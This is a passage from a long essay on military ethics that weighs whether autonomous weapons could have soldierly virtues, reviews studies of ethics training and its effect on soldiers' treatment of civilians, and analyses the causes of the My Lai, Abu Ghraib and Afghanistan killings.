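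*Robotic Virtue, Military Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers* (Syse and Cook, 2023) offers one possible answer. It considers how fear helps people understand what is at stake in a war fought with AI. A machine that has never feared anything might overlook what a frightened person would notice. This is also a prediction that could turn out to be false.

### Respect for the person in the sights

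Sparrow's main objection would apply even to a machine that never chose a wrong target. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we deliberately do to a person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". A soldier who checks whether the figure by the road is a farmer acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked. When a machine does the checking, no human being acknowledges the target in this way, and in a sense nobody decides that he should die.

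This objection covers more people than the worry about wrong labels does. Sparrow thinks robots may become very reliable at identifying tanks and warships within a limited area. But tanks and warships have crews, and the demand for respect applies to those crews as much as to a farmer.

He also sees a difficulty in treating the robot as the killer, as the argument does, because it may only be a tool with which an officer kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away rarely knows who will die, and someone who lays a mine cannot know. If using those weapons is compatible with respect, it is hard to see why using a robot is not. But a weapon looks less like a mere tool the more its makers praise it for making complex decisions alone.

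Sparrow therefore relies partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt, and what expresses contempt depends partly on a society's conventions. He takes public hostility to killer robots as evidence that most people think sending one to kill somebody treats that person "like vermin". He thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

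A response in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. Their admission carries some weight because two of the three helped devise the right-reasons argument.

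The appeal to convention is more modest than the claim that nobody decides, and easier to defend, but it holds only as long as the convention does. If machines turned out to accept surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, people might stop thinking of the machines as an insult.

AI advisers raise a milder form of the question. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that people maintain respect for those affected to the extent that they still make the decision to kill. That seems right for an officer who studies the evidence on one truck, but not for one who hurriedly approves a list of 27 trucks without thinking about anybody inside them.

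### Four virtues with nothing to lose

Sparrow had raised similar doubts about human drone pilots in 2013. He argued that people who kill from thousands of kilometres away have little use for courage, honour, mercy or loyalty. *Virtues and Rules in War* (Rebera and Wood, 2025) recounts his argument and defends the pilots on all four virtues. This defence also helps to show how much of each virtue a machine could have.

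**Courage** means overcoming fear for the sake of something good. Pilots who are physically safe may still fear doing wrong or letting their comrades down, so they can show moral courage. Rebera and Wood cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, who thought most men had less moral than physical courage. A machine has no fear to overcome, but it could be steady. For example, it could keep reporting that there is a child on the motorbike while three officers insist it is a parcel. But a model risks nothing by disagreeing, so it can be stubborn as easily as steadfast. Its developers would have to teach it to give way to new evidence but not to pressure alone.

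**Honour** gives soldiers a motive to obey the laws of war. Sparrow suspected that risk-free killing was dishonourable, though he found the intuition hard to explain. Rebera and Wood reply that soldiers may fire on a fleeing enemy who cannot shoot back at that moment. Osiel bases honour on pride in the profession, which a machine lacks. A machine could still behave the same whether or not anyone was watching, and never fake a surrender to lure the enemy closer.

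The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests a partial substitute for shame. Robots will sometimes make mistakes, so military robots should be able to interpret and respond properly to human blame. Human blame could also raise the guilt value in Arkin's system after a mistake the robot had not noticed.

**Mercy** is holding back, out of compassion, from harm that one would be justified in inflicting. The Strategy Bridge notes that because people can feel compassion, they can choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. A machine without compassion cannot be merciful in this sense. Training could still give it a tendency to spare lawful targets when killing them would achieve very little, and the people spared would benefit just as much. But nobody can count on a soldier's mercy, whereas a model running in a thousand drones would probably make the same exception every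 time, and the enemy would learn how to meet its conditions. Commanders would then have to decide, as a matter of policy, how much mercy to allow.

**Loyalty**, as Sparrow describes it, involves a willingness to take risks and make sacrifices. Rebera and Wood reply that armies also teach loyalty to distant things such as the state or the constitution, so a pilot can be loyal without having comrades nearby. A machine sacrifices nothing, but it can dependably serve the people authorised to command it. Loyalty is probably the easiest of the four virtues to imitate and the least reassuring to civilians, because armies already tend to teach too much loyalty to their own side. A machine's loyalty may also be easy to transfer, since an enemy who captures a copy of a model can try to retrain it, whereas captured soldiers can refuse to help.

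### What soldiers may lose

Even a machine that imitated all four virtues perfectly could weaken them in the people around it. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this "moral deskilling". Automated machine tools once made machinists' skills less valuable, and she fears that weapons which choose targets could do the same to soldiers' skill in using force ethically. Virtue requires that skill, and people acquire it only by repeatedly making decisions about force and learning from the results. If machines decide whom to attack and how hard, soldiers will get too little practice.

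Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that machines might decide better than people. She thinks something important would still be lost, partly because ideals of military virtue keep soldiers within the moral community they come home to and help former enemies trust each other again.

In her view, keeping a human supervisor does not solve the problem. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack and may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines. To overrule a decision well, people also need experience making similar decisions, which they might never get in an automated force. This complicates any plan in which an AI warns a named officer and leaves the decision to that officer, who must still be able to judge the warning.

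Vallor doubts that war games and simulators carry enough moral weight to teach real virtue. If she is right, peacetime armies have always had this problem, because many of their members have never had to decide whether to shoot anyone. She accepts that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question, and in 2013 she described a risk without measuring any actual loss of skill. She would automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate. Elsewhere, she thinks AI could point out morally important features of a battlefield or give soldiers feedback on their own decisions.

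As Rebera and Wood explain, Schulzke, another military ethicist, thinks virtue suits soldiers who must decide quickly under fire. Remote operators of unmanned weapons are safer and better rested, and can often delay an attack without endangering themselves. Armies can therefore hold them to more rules, and more demanding ones. These rules also make the operators' conduct more uniform and easier to check.

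Rebera and Wood agree that armies should expect more of these operators, but they don't think rules should replace good character. When a rule is easy to apply, a person of good character will usually see what to do without it, and hard cases take judgment with or without a rule.

Their best example comes from Ukraine, where in 2023 drone pilots hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, up and down his trench until he raised his hands and pleaded with them. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to strike. Officers conferred briefly and ordered his capture, and he soon followed directions to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who first made contact said that "even though he has killed our boys, I still felt sorry for him".

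A single surrender shows that drone pilots can feel compassion through a screen, but not how often they do. The example is less relevant to autonomous weapons. Many Ukrainian pilots work near the front in constant danger, so they are not the safe operators Sparrow and Schulzke had in mind. More importantly, people were still watching Anitin and deciding what to do with him, whereas Vallor worries about what happens when nobody has to.

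Rebera and Wood recognise that working with AI requires specific habits. Soldiers need to resist automation bias and keep listening to subordinates who disagree with an algorithm's output.

However, some of the people who get practice in deciding whom to kill are badly hurt by it. Moral injury is the lasting distress that can follow when people do, or fail to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar ask whether armies should use autonomous weapons to spare soldiers this injury. They treat it as a deterioration of character, which a just society ought to prevent. Killing may damage soldiers' character, but handing the killing to machines may stop their character from developing. They conclude that the trade-offs are problematic.

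The relief might also be smaller than it looks. Somebody still has to launch the weapon, and may learn a week later that it killed a family. That person could feel as guilty as a rifleman would, without having had the chance to hold fire.

The trade-off is also much worse for some uses than for others. When machines shoot down incoming missiles, soldiers lose little moral practice and are spared little distress. Automating decisions about killing people would relieve soldiers the most, but those are the decisions Vallor thinks soldiers need to keep making.

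## Does ethics training change how soldiers behave?

Vallor's fear that machines will make soldiers lose their virtue assumes that armies know how to instil it. Few researchers have tested whether armies can. They can rarely follow a patrol and record how it treats civilians, so most of them question soldiers. They ask what soldiers believe, what they would do in a hypothetical case, what they have done, or what they have seen others do. Only the last two concern actual conduct, and both rely on the soldiers' own accounts.

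### Two Red Cross studies

The ICRC has published two large studies of why fighters obey or break the law of war, and they give different advice. In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) argued that the ICRC should teach the law as a legal and political matter, not a moral one, because "the idea that the combatant is morally autonomous is mistaken". In their account, fighters do what their group and superiors expect, and tell themselves that the enemy started it or that the victims deserved it. Fighters who reason this way can stretch a value to fit what they want to do, but they can't make an illegal act legal. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard therefore recommended training, strict orders and punishment, even for lesser offences, before worse ones come to seem normal.

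The study drew on earlier research in psychology, a 1999 survey of about 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones, and questionnaires from about 100 current or former combatants in each of four countries. Nearly everywhere, people agreed that war has limits and that nobody should attack civilians. They agreed less on harder questions, such as those about civilians who were helping the enemy.

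This is good evidence that knowing a rule and approving of it are not enough to make people apply it. It is much weaker evidence that orders and sanctions work, because the researchers did not compare units that punished offences with units that did not. They also measured whether people applied the law by asking what they intended to do.

Fourteen years later, Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War* kept the advice on training, orders and punishment but rejected the advice to leave values out. It reports surveys and interviews with 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In both armies, the threat of punishment under domestic and military law influenced soldiers much more than the threat under international law. Their group's informal norms and the official "army values" influenced them even more. Terry and McQuinn conclude that restraint lasts better when soldiers think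 of an abuse as "not who we are" as well as against the rules.

Terry and McQuinn did not follow the same soldiers over time, so their claim that the influence of values lasts longer than that of punishment is a reasonable guess. Soldiers may also prefer to tell a researcher that honour guides them, rather than fear of prison. Terry and McQuinn are not quite consistent about the size of the difference. They write in one passage that values have more influence than punishment, and in another that values can be "as powerful".

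The two studies also agree more than their advice suggests. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard accept that people who act from conviction keep it up longer than people who act under constraint, but they doubt that many soldiers would follow their convictions when a superior they regard as legitimate tells them to do something else.

### A bomb-maker in a residential area

The Australian survey included an experiment, which is more informative than asking soldiers what influences them. Participants read about a bomb-maker in a residential area and had to advise their commander whether to attack, knowing that civilians would probably be hurt. Some read only this, while others also learned that the unit's legal officer thought the attack would violate the law of war, that most of the unit thought it unethical, or both.

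Soldiers who heard only about their comrades' objections were roughly ambivalent about the attack, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Those who also heard about the law turned against the attack, officers most of all. Terry and McQuinn add that officers responded more than other ranks to each piece of information on its own.

Other questions varied how many comrades objected to an operation that would kill many civilians. Soldiers leaned more towards restraint as the share of objectors rose, but additional objectors made less difference once half the unit objected. Terry and McQuinn take this to mean that an army need not persuade every soldier, since half a unit or fewer can make the others more careful.

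The experiment shows that law and peers together can shift soldiers' advice about an imaginary attack. That is encouraging for civilians, but it gives little support to people who want to credit character. Soldiers who change their minds because half the platoon has done so are not showing a settled disposition, and they might change back if the platoon wanted revenge. Terry and McQuinn call informal norms a "double-edged sword". The experiment doesn't show what the same soldiers would advise if the lawyer were absent and their friends favoured the attack.

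### The combatant's trilemma

The Australian results concern information that soldiers had just received. In *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, Bell (2022), who also carried out the Australian and Philippine research, looked at the effects of years of training. Bell argues that soldiers see protecting civilians as one part of a "combatant's trilemma", in which it competes with military advantage and the safety of their own side.

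In *How to Train Your Dragoon*, Ratner illustrates this with an enemy outpost next to a civilian house. An airstrike would destroy the outpost without endangering any soldiers, but it might kill the people in the house. An assault on foot would be safer for the civilians but more dangerous for the soldiers. Leaving the outpost alone would keep both groups safe, but it would also leave the enemy unharmed.

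Bell put such trade-offs to cadets at West Point, the US Army's four-year academy, and to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), who train part-time while attending civilian universities. Bell also included civilian students for comparison. The table shows how students near the end of their course differed from those at the start.

| Trade-off | West Point | ROTC | Civilian students |
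|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a civilian to accomplish a mission | Less approval | Less approval | No real change |
| Killing a civilian to save a soldier | From mostly for to mostly against | No real change | No real change |
| Risking one's own unit to limit civilian deaths | More willing | No real change | No real change |

Both kinds of military training made cadets less willing to sacrifice civilians for the mission. Only West Point made cadets less willing to sacrifice civilians for a comrade. Ratner points out that West Point is the most intense and expensive training the army gives young officers.

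First-year cadets in both programmes gave similar answers, so West Point did not simply admit gentler people. However, Bell compared new cadets with different cadets who were about to graduate. Some cadets who disliked the academy's values may have left before graduating, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

People also bring some of their views to training. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed ROTC cadets close to becoming officers and found that their attitudes to protecting civilians varied with the political party they favoured, a difference that training had not entirely removed.

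West Point cadets study more law than ROTC cadets do, but the extra law classes did not appear to explain the change in their answers. Graduates credited simulations, discussions of leadership problems and meetings with combat veterans. This fits the view that people acquire restraint by practising it among people of good character. However, the finding is about opinions that cadets gave in a classroom, long before they faced combat.

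### What happened under those officers

In a later summary of this research, Bell tries to study conduct rather than opinions by asking American veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who led them. Veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced the law of war more often than other officers did. They reported no clear difference in how strictly the two groups enforced other rules, so West Point graduates were not just stricter in general.

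The same veterans tended to say that West Point graduates emphasized ethical values and protecting civilians more, but Bell notes that these differences were too small, given the sample, to rule out chance. People who cite this survey as proof that character works should probably mention that its clear result was about enforcing rules and that its results about values were only suggestive.

Bell also asked whether leaders had told their units to protect civilians because of "who we are as American soldiers" or because it was right. Units whose leaders had done so were much more likely, according to their members, to have made civilian protection a priority. The link held after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat, time under fire, population density and year of deployment.

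Each veteran described both the leader and the unit, which is a weakness. A veteran who is proud of the unit will tend to remember a principled officer and considerate comrades, while a bitter one may remember neither. Bell asked several related questions and got similar answers, which makes a fluke less likely but doesn't remove this bias. "Prioritized" is also vague, because a veteran could agree that the unit prioritized civilians without having any idea how many it had killed.

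Terry and McQuinn cite an analysis by Bell of conflict data from Afghanistan and Iraq. It suggests that American units used less violence against civilians if their officers had received more intensive training in restraint, after accounting for the officers' ability as combat leaders. Of the research covered here, this analysis comes closest to measuring what happened to civilians. It can't settle whether the training caused the difference, because armies don't assign officers to units at random and some units fight in much worse places than others.

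Instructors at Australia's Royal Military College observed cadets' conduct directly, though only in an exercise. During a week in which cadets went short of food and sleep, instructors tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, though they would presumably have given good answers on a questionnaire the week before. The college later played the cadets anonymised recordings, which shocked them. Its ethics programme now includes training under this kind of stress.

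### What soldiers in Iraq said and did

In 2006, the US Army added questions on battlefield ethics to its annual mental health survey in Iraq, and some of the answers alarmed its leaders. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* reports that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. The statement about dignity, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, referred to "all noncombatants", so a few of those who disagreed may have been thinking of particular people who had helped insurgents, but this could hardly explain why about half the soldiers surveyed did not agree.

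*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives more detail on the 1,320 soldiers in that survey. Only 44 percent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, and 31 percent for needlessly destroying property. Thirty-seven percent had themselves insulted or cursed at non-combatants, 13 percent had needlessly damaged or destroyed property, and 6 percent had needlessly hit or kicked someone.

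About half the soldiers would not endorse treating all civilians with respect, but about one in seventeen admitted to hitting a civilian. Some of the others no doubt lied, and some spent most of the deployment on a base where they met few Iraqis. Even so, many soldiers seem to have behaved better than their attitudes would suggest. Orders, supervision or fear of punishment, rather than character, may have held them back. The 2004 Red Cross study found the reverse, with people endorsing the law in general and then making exceptions. Either way, a soldier's stated values are a poor guide to what the soldier will do.

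A second survey in 2007 produced nearly the same figures, and the army still had no systematic training programme to address them. A general commanding a division in Iraq then ordered one.

### Ninety minutes of film clips

The resulting course took 60 to 90 minutes. Soldiers watched short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, showing, for example, an enraged attack on villagers and a soldier trying to tell whether a child was a fighter. They then discussed the clips with their own leaders, who had a script and connected it to the unit's current problems. Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, until the whole division had taken part.

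Warner and colleagues assessed the course in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Their baseline was the anonymous answers that 397 members of the brigade had given in the 2007 survey. Three to four months after the course, they invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers to answer the same questions, and 421 agreed. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Answer | Before | After | Clear difference? |
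|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at non-combatants | 29.7 | 20.7 | Yes |
| Damaged or destroyed property without need | 13.6 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant without need | 6.1 | 3.3 | No |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Said their unit ignored the rules of engagement | 3.3 | 2.6 | No |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 41.6 | 64.4 | Yes |
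| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8 | 27.3 | Yes |

These are large changes for an hour and a half of training. The drop in mistreatment that soldiers saw is especially useful evidence, because people have less reason to hide what others did than what they did themselves. But the survey did not ask whether soldiers had killed civilians unlawfully, and the drop in hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, could be due to chance. More than a third of soldiers still did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, and no one counted how many actually reported anything.

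The main problem is that every soldier in the brigade took the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Warner and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a randomised trial was impossible in the middle of a war. Attitudes might have improved anyway as the deployment went on, but Warner and colleagues reply that in the 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse, which makes a spontaneous improvement less likely.

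That does not address the possibility that the fighting had eased. About half the soldiers in each survey said they had been attacked or ambushed during the deployment, although the second group had been there roughly seven months longer. The same people may have kept getting attacked, or the later months may have been quieter. Warner and colleagues found that combat exposure predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured, and that post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict mistreatment once they had allowed for combat. So if the brigade had seen less fighting in the three months before the second survey, it would probably have behaved better even without the films.

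Soldiers might also have learned which answers were expected. In the course they learned which acts their leaders disapproved of, and a few months later they answered a survey about whether they had done those things. Anonymity reduces the wish to give the right answer but doesn't entirely remove it. On the other hand, soldiers who had taken the course may have recognised more of their own acts as unnecessary and so reported more of them, which would have hidden some of the improvement.

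The course probably did some good. The fall in damaged property is too large to be due to chance, and several measures moved in the same direction. It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the change came from the course.

### Leaders, comrades and the fear of being caught

If the course worked, Warner and colleagues credit leaders' discussions, which made expectations clearer, and think the films themselves were probably not the reason. Soldiers may therefore have changed their behavior without coming to care more about Iraqis. For example, a soldier might stop smashing a family's furniture because he knows his sergeant hates it, while his opinion of the family stays the same.

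Terry and McQuinn also found that junior non-commissioned officers, such as corporals and sergeants, influence junior soldiers more than anyone else. Good Authority reports that these junior leaders are themselves more resistant to norms of restraint, and calls this a "paradox of rank". An army that focuses only on training its officers may therefore fail to reach the people who influence privates most. *Combatant rank and socialization to norms of restraint* (Bell and Terry, 2021) examined the effect of rank in the Australian and Philippine armies.

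Fear of punishment could explain some of the improvement too. The course reminded soldiers that they could be tried in a military court for killing non-combatants. It also seems to have made them more willing to report each other. A soldier who thinks six in ten comrades would report him, rather than four in ten, has more reason to behave, even if he has learned nothing about respect.

Values training can also strengthen the wrong value. The United States teaches foreign armies both to respect human rights and to obey civilian authorities, and *Mixed Messages* (Joyce, 2021) argues that conflicts between the two sometimes lead to abuses. *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce, 2022) reports an experiment in which Liberian soldiers faced with such a conflict put loyalty to their unit, the military and shared goals first. This pattern was stronger among soldiers with more American training. The training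 may not have caused their loyalty, since soldiers who were already committed may have received more of it. But the result fits Olsthoorn's complaint that armies are much better at teaching loyalty to the group than loyalty to a principle.

### Character as distinct from rules

Terry and McQuinn distinguish three ways soldiers can adopt a norm. They may follow it because they expect a reward or punishment, because their group expects it of them, or because it has become part of who they are. Only the last is much like virtue, but a soldier who follows the norm for any of these reasons could give a good answer on a survey.

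The Australian experiment mostly demonstrates the second. The course in Iraq could have worked through any of the three. West Point is the best evidence for the third, because the cadets there had come to accept risks to their own side for the sake of strangers, and they said so in anonymous answers that nobody was going to punish or praise. But nobody has followed the same cadets into combat to see whether those who gave the best answers behaved best.

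None of these studies tested character training without teaching rules as well. West Point teaches law along with ethics, and Bell uses "IHL training" (for international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war) to mean both together. The course in Iraq covered the Geneva Conventions and the rules of engagement as well as army values. The evidence therefore supports adding values to rules, but not replacing rules with values, which hardly any army has proposed. It also gives an AI developer little reason to expect that a model's good answers about civilians will carry over to its actions.

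A fairer test would randomly assign platoons to a course on the rules alone or to one that also covered the reasons and values behind them. Researchers would then need to compare the platoons' conduct months later, preferably after their leaders had changed. If the second group's advantage disappeared when the sergeant who taught the course left, the soldiers' restraint had depended on the sergeant rather than on values they had adopted.

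## Why trained soldiers still commit atrocities

Surveys depend on what soldiers choose to reveal. Official inquiries into massacres give much better detail about what soldiers did, because investigators can question witnesses under oath and compare their accounts with photographs and reports. But these inquiries study units that failed and rarely look as closely at similar units that did not. Inquiries into American forces in Vietnam and Iraq and Australian forces in Afghanistan describe many of the same causes, although the soldiers' training ranged from poor to excellent.

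### My Lai

On March 16, 1968, an American infantry company attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai, where it expected to find a Viet Cong unit. Probasco and Jang explain in *Military AI* (2025) that the intelligence was wrong and that the company found mostly old men, women and children. The soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people and also committed rape and torture.

The army's inquiry into the My Lai massacre, led by Lieutenant General William Peers, found that the men had not been properly trained in the law of war, the protection of non-combatants or the rules of engagement. Many apparently never read the pocket cards they had been given about treating captives humanely. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, testified at his trial that his instructors had taught him to carry out an order first and complain afterwards. A court martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering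 at least 22 villagers. He was the only person convicted for the massacre, and he served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest.

Hugh Thompson had two crewmen in his helicopter, Glenn Andreotta and Lawrence Colburn. In a crewman's account that Probasco and Jang quote, Thompson and a lieutenant screamed at each other over some villagers in a bunker, and the lieutenant told Thompson to mind his own business. Thompson went to the bunker himself while his crew covered him, and nobody fired. Later, Andreotta climbed into a ditch full of bodies and brought out a living child.

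Some of the infantrymen refused too. Calley ordered Robert Maples to turn his machine gun on villagers in a ditch, and Maples refused. Harry Stanley also refused to shoot. Their refusals kept them from committing murder but did not save the people in the ditch, whom other men shot. Thompson could do more because he had an aircraft and an armed crew, and answered to a different commander.

My Lai is weak evidence that ethics training fails, since these men had received so little of it.

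### Abu Ghraib

In late 2003, American military police at Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad, beat, stripped and sexually humiliated Iraqi prisoners, and photographed the abuse. Most of the guards later convicted belonged to one company of reservists.

Major General Antonio Taguba, who investigated for the army, found that the guards' brigade had prepared them badly for running a prison and taught them very little about the Geneva Conventions. A later panel under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, reported that the prison at one point had only about one guard for every 75 prisoners, and placed some of the responsibility on people much higher up. ReligionLink recommends an appendix to the panel's report that explains how predictable abuse is in the wrong social circumstances.

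The courts convicted eleven soldiers of abuse, none of them an officer. In an academic abstract reproduced in *Why Good People Ignore Abuse*, researchers including an expert witness at three of the trials argue that the government's own reports point to senior people who set up unlawful techniques. That doesn't clear the guards, several of whom plainly went beyond anything an interrogator had asked for.

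Taguba named three people who had behaved well. William Kimbro, a navy dog handler, refused to join improper interrogations despite pressure from intelligence staff. David Sutton, a lieutenant from another military police company, stopped an incident of abuse and reported it. Joseph Darby, who served in the same company as the abusers, gave investigators the photographs. Like Thompson at My Lai, Kimbro and Sutton came from outside the offending unit.

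### The Brereton report

In 2016 the chief of the Australian Army asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) to look into rumours about Australian special forces in Afghanistan. Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve major general, led the inquiry and interviewed 423 witnesses. IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), usually called the Brereton report, presents his findings. The soldiers had extensive training in the law of war and all knew that they could not kill prisoners, and no witness claimed to have misunderstood the law.

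Brereton found credible information about 23 incidents in which Australians unlawfully killed a total of 39 people, and two in which they treated someone cruelly. He linked 25 current or former service members to these incidents. None of the killings was a disputable decision in the heat of battle, and most of the dead were prisoners. According to the Australian Department of Defence, most of the alleged killings took place in 2012 and 2013, and some in 2009 and 2010.

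"Credible information" means roughly reasonable grounds for suspicion, not a finding of guilt. Brereton examined another 28 incidents in detail and found the allegations unsubstantiated.

The killings began with patrol commanders, who were only corporals or sergeants. Some of them made junior soldiers shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". The patrol would then plant a weapon or radio (a "throwdown") beside the body, photograph it and agree on a cover story.

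Brereton found no evidence that any subordinate who was told or encouraged to commit an unlawful killing had objected to it or even questioned it. Some officers tried to regain control of their troops, but other soldiers ostracised them and their superiors often failed to support them.

He recommended that the federal police investigate 19 people. In March 2023, police charged Oliver Schulz, a former member of the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), with murdering an Afghan man in 2012. In April 2026, they arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, another former SAS soldier and a holder of the Victoria Cross, Australia's highest award for bravery. The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026) reports that police accuse him of murdering five unarmed detainees, or ordering their murders, between 2009 and 2012. He denies the accusations. The New Daily's *Ben Roberts-Smith's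 business empire takes a spirited turn* (2026) reports that he was on bail awaiting trial in mid-November.

Roberts-Smith had earlier sued newspapers for defamation over similar allegations. In 2023 a judge found, on the balance of probabilities, that he had murdered four unarmed men or been complicit in their murders, and his appeal failed in 2025. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Ben Roberts-Smith breaks silence to slam AFP over dramatic Sydney Airport arrest* (Henry and Dowling, 2026) reports that he doubts whether any jury could be impartial but is "trusting again in the system".

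Others have accused the inquiry's investigators of misusing their powers and harming witnesses psychologically. According to IGADF (2026), a former chief justice of Tasmania and a former law enforcement integrity commissioner reviewed these claims, listened to recordings of interviews, and rejected the substance of every allegation. IGADF also describes a separate inquiry into the culture in which officers had commanded special forces, which did not find that officers had known of war crimes or had reasonable grounds to suspect them. The inspector-general appointed the people who carried out both reviews, so critics may not be satisfied, but nothing has emerged to overturn Brereton's main findings.

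### Six causes

Six causes appear in all three cases, though not with equal force.

1. **Pressure from orders.** Before My Lai, the company's captain told his men that civilians would have left for market by the time they attacked. They later disagreed about whether he had also told them to kill everyone, which he denied. The Abu Ghraib guards got hints, such as a request to "loosen this guy up". In Afghanistan the order could hardly have been clearer, and it came from a patrol commander whom Brereton calls a "demigod" to new SAS soldiers, able to make or break their careers. Those who had worked for years to join dreaded being called a "lemon".

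2. **A unit culture that replaces official values.** The SAS had a tradition of quiet professionalism, but a clique of sergeants and corporals preferred to be "warrior heroes", and some patrols competed over how many enemies they killed. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes a subculture that became normal over time and that junior soldiers learned from their seniors. The Strategist cites Andrew Hastie, a politician and former SAS officer, who says that a better warrior culture survived alongside it but did not prevail.

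3. **Language that dehumanises.** Peers found that soldiers used contemptuous names for the Vietnamese. The guards at Abu Ghraib gave prisoners mocking nicknames. Australians called a man who ran from a compound a "squirter", and some came to think that they could shoot any squirter, armed or not. It is hard to tell how much such words cause cruelty and how much they merely go with it, but this one made it easier to treat running away as a hostile act.

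4. **Gradual steps.** The company at My Lai had already abused prisoners and villagers without punishment. Throwdowns probably began as a way to avoid questions when a man whom soldiers had shot lawfully turned out to have no weapon. The same trick could later hide a murder, and by then the soldiers had the equipment, the practice and a secret to protect.

5. **Fatigue and anger.** The soldiers at My Lai had suffered dozens of casualties, and a booby trap had killed a popular sergeant two days earlier. The guards at Abu Ghraib worked long shifts in a prison that came under mortar fire. The Australians kept returning to Afghanistan, often with waivers of the rule that they should have a year at home between deployments. They also resented the release of insurgents they had captured. Still, rage explains little about a patrol that secures a compound, chooses a prisoner and plans the photographs.

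6. **Weak supervision.** After My Lai, headquarters received a report of 128 enemy dead and only three captured weapons, which should have made somebody suspicious. At Abu Ghraib, it was unclear whether the military police or the intelligence staff were in charge. Australian troop commanders usually watched from a distance and could not see what happened in the compounds. Their superiors tended to believe the soldiers' reports and to dismiss villagers' complaints as propaganda or attempts to get compensation.

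These causes reinforce each other. Fatigue that a night's sleep might fix under a good sergeant becomes a real danger under one who keeps count of kills. The inquiries cannot show how much each cause contributed, because they did not compare these units with others that faced the same pressures and behaved well.

Brereton's one rough comparison was with the 2nd Commando Regiment, which fought in the same war. He found no consistent pattern of misconduct there and thought this was because its officers had kept practical command of operations, but he could not rule out that the commandos were better at keeping quiet. He also warned against blaming everything on circumstances, since the psychology of individual patrol commanders mattered too.

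### The situationist argument

The philosophers John Doris and Dominic Murphy put much more weight on circumstances. They are situationists, who believe that circumstances explain behaviour better than character traits do. In a 2007 paper on My Lai and Abu Ghraib, they argued roughly as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for what they do only if they have "normative competence". In a talk from University of Oxford Podcasts, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale explains this as the ability to notice ethical considerations, make ethical judgments and control one's behaviour accordingly.
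2. Experiments show that quite mild pressures can interfere with this ability.
3. The pressures of war are far stronger and last much longer.
4. So war often impairs soldiers' normative competence, and those who commit atrocities in that state are often not to blame.

In the best-known experiment, run by Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but in the standard version 26 of 40 volunteers went all the way to 450 volts. In a 1973 study, students training for the clergy passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, but only 10 percent of those in a hurry did. Combat is a much stronger pressure than being late, so one should not expect much restraint from an exhausted nineteen-year-old whose sergeant has just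 died.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton took a similar view of the same two cases, calling each an "atrocity-producing situation" in *Conditions of Atrocity*, published in The Nation. On this view, most ordinary people will do wrong in such conditions, so an army that tries to improve its soldiers' character is addressing the wrong cause.

The argument both excuses soldiers and predicts how they will behave, and critics have mostly attacked the excuse. *When Soldiers Are Victims, but Real Victims Are Forgotten* asks readers to imagine that soldiers have murdered their family, and that someone then explains that the killers are victims too. *Situationism, normative competence, and responsibility for wartime behavior* also defends holding such soldiers responsible, partly because killing a captive can express contempt for him even if the killer's judgment is impaired. The excuse is especially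 weak for the Australian killings, because soldiers who stage a photograph and rehearse a story evidently know that other people would condemn what they did.

Armies have more reason to care about the prediction, which could be true even if every killer is fully to blame.

### Three replies to the prediction

Many people resist pressure to harm others. Fourteen of Milgram's 40 volunteers stopped before the end, and *Military virtues for today* criticizes most accounts for leaving such people out. It adds that well-trained soldiers may resist pressure better than the students who take part in many experiments.

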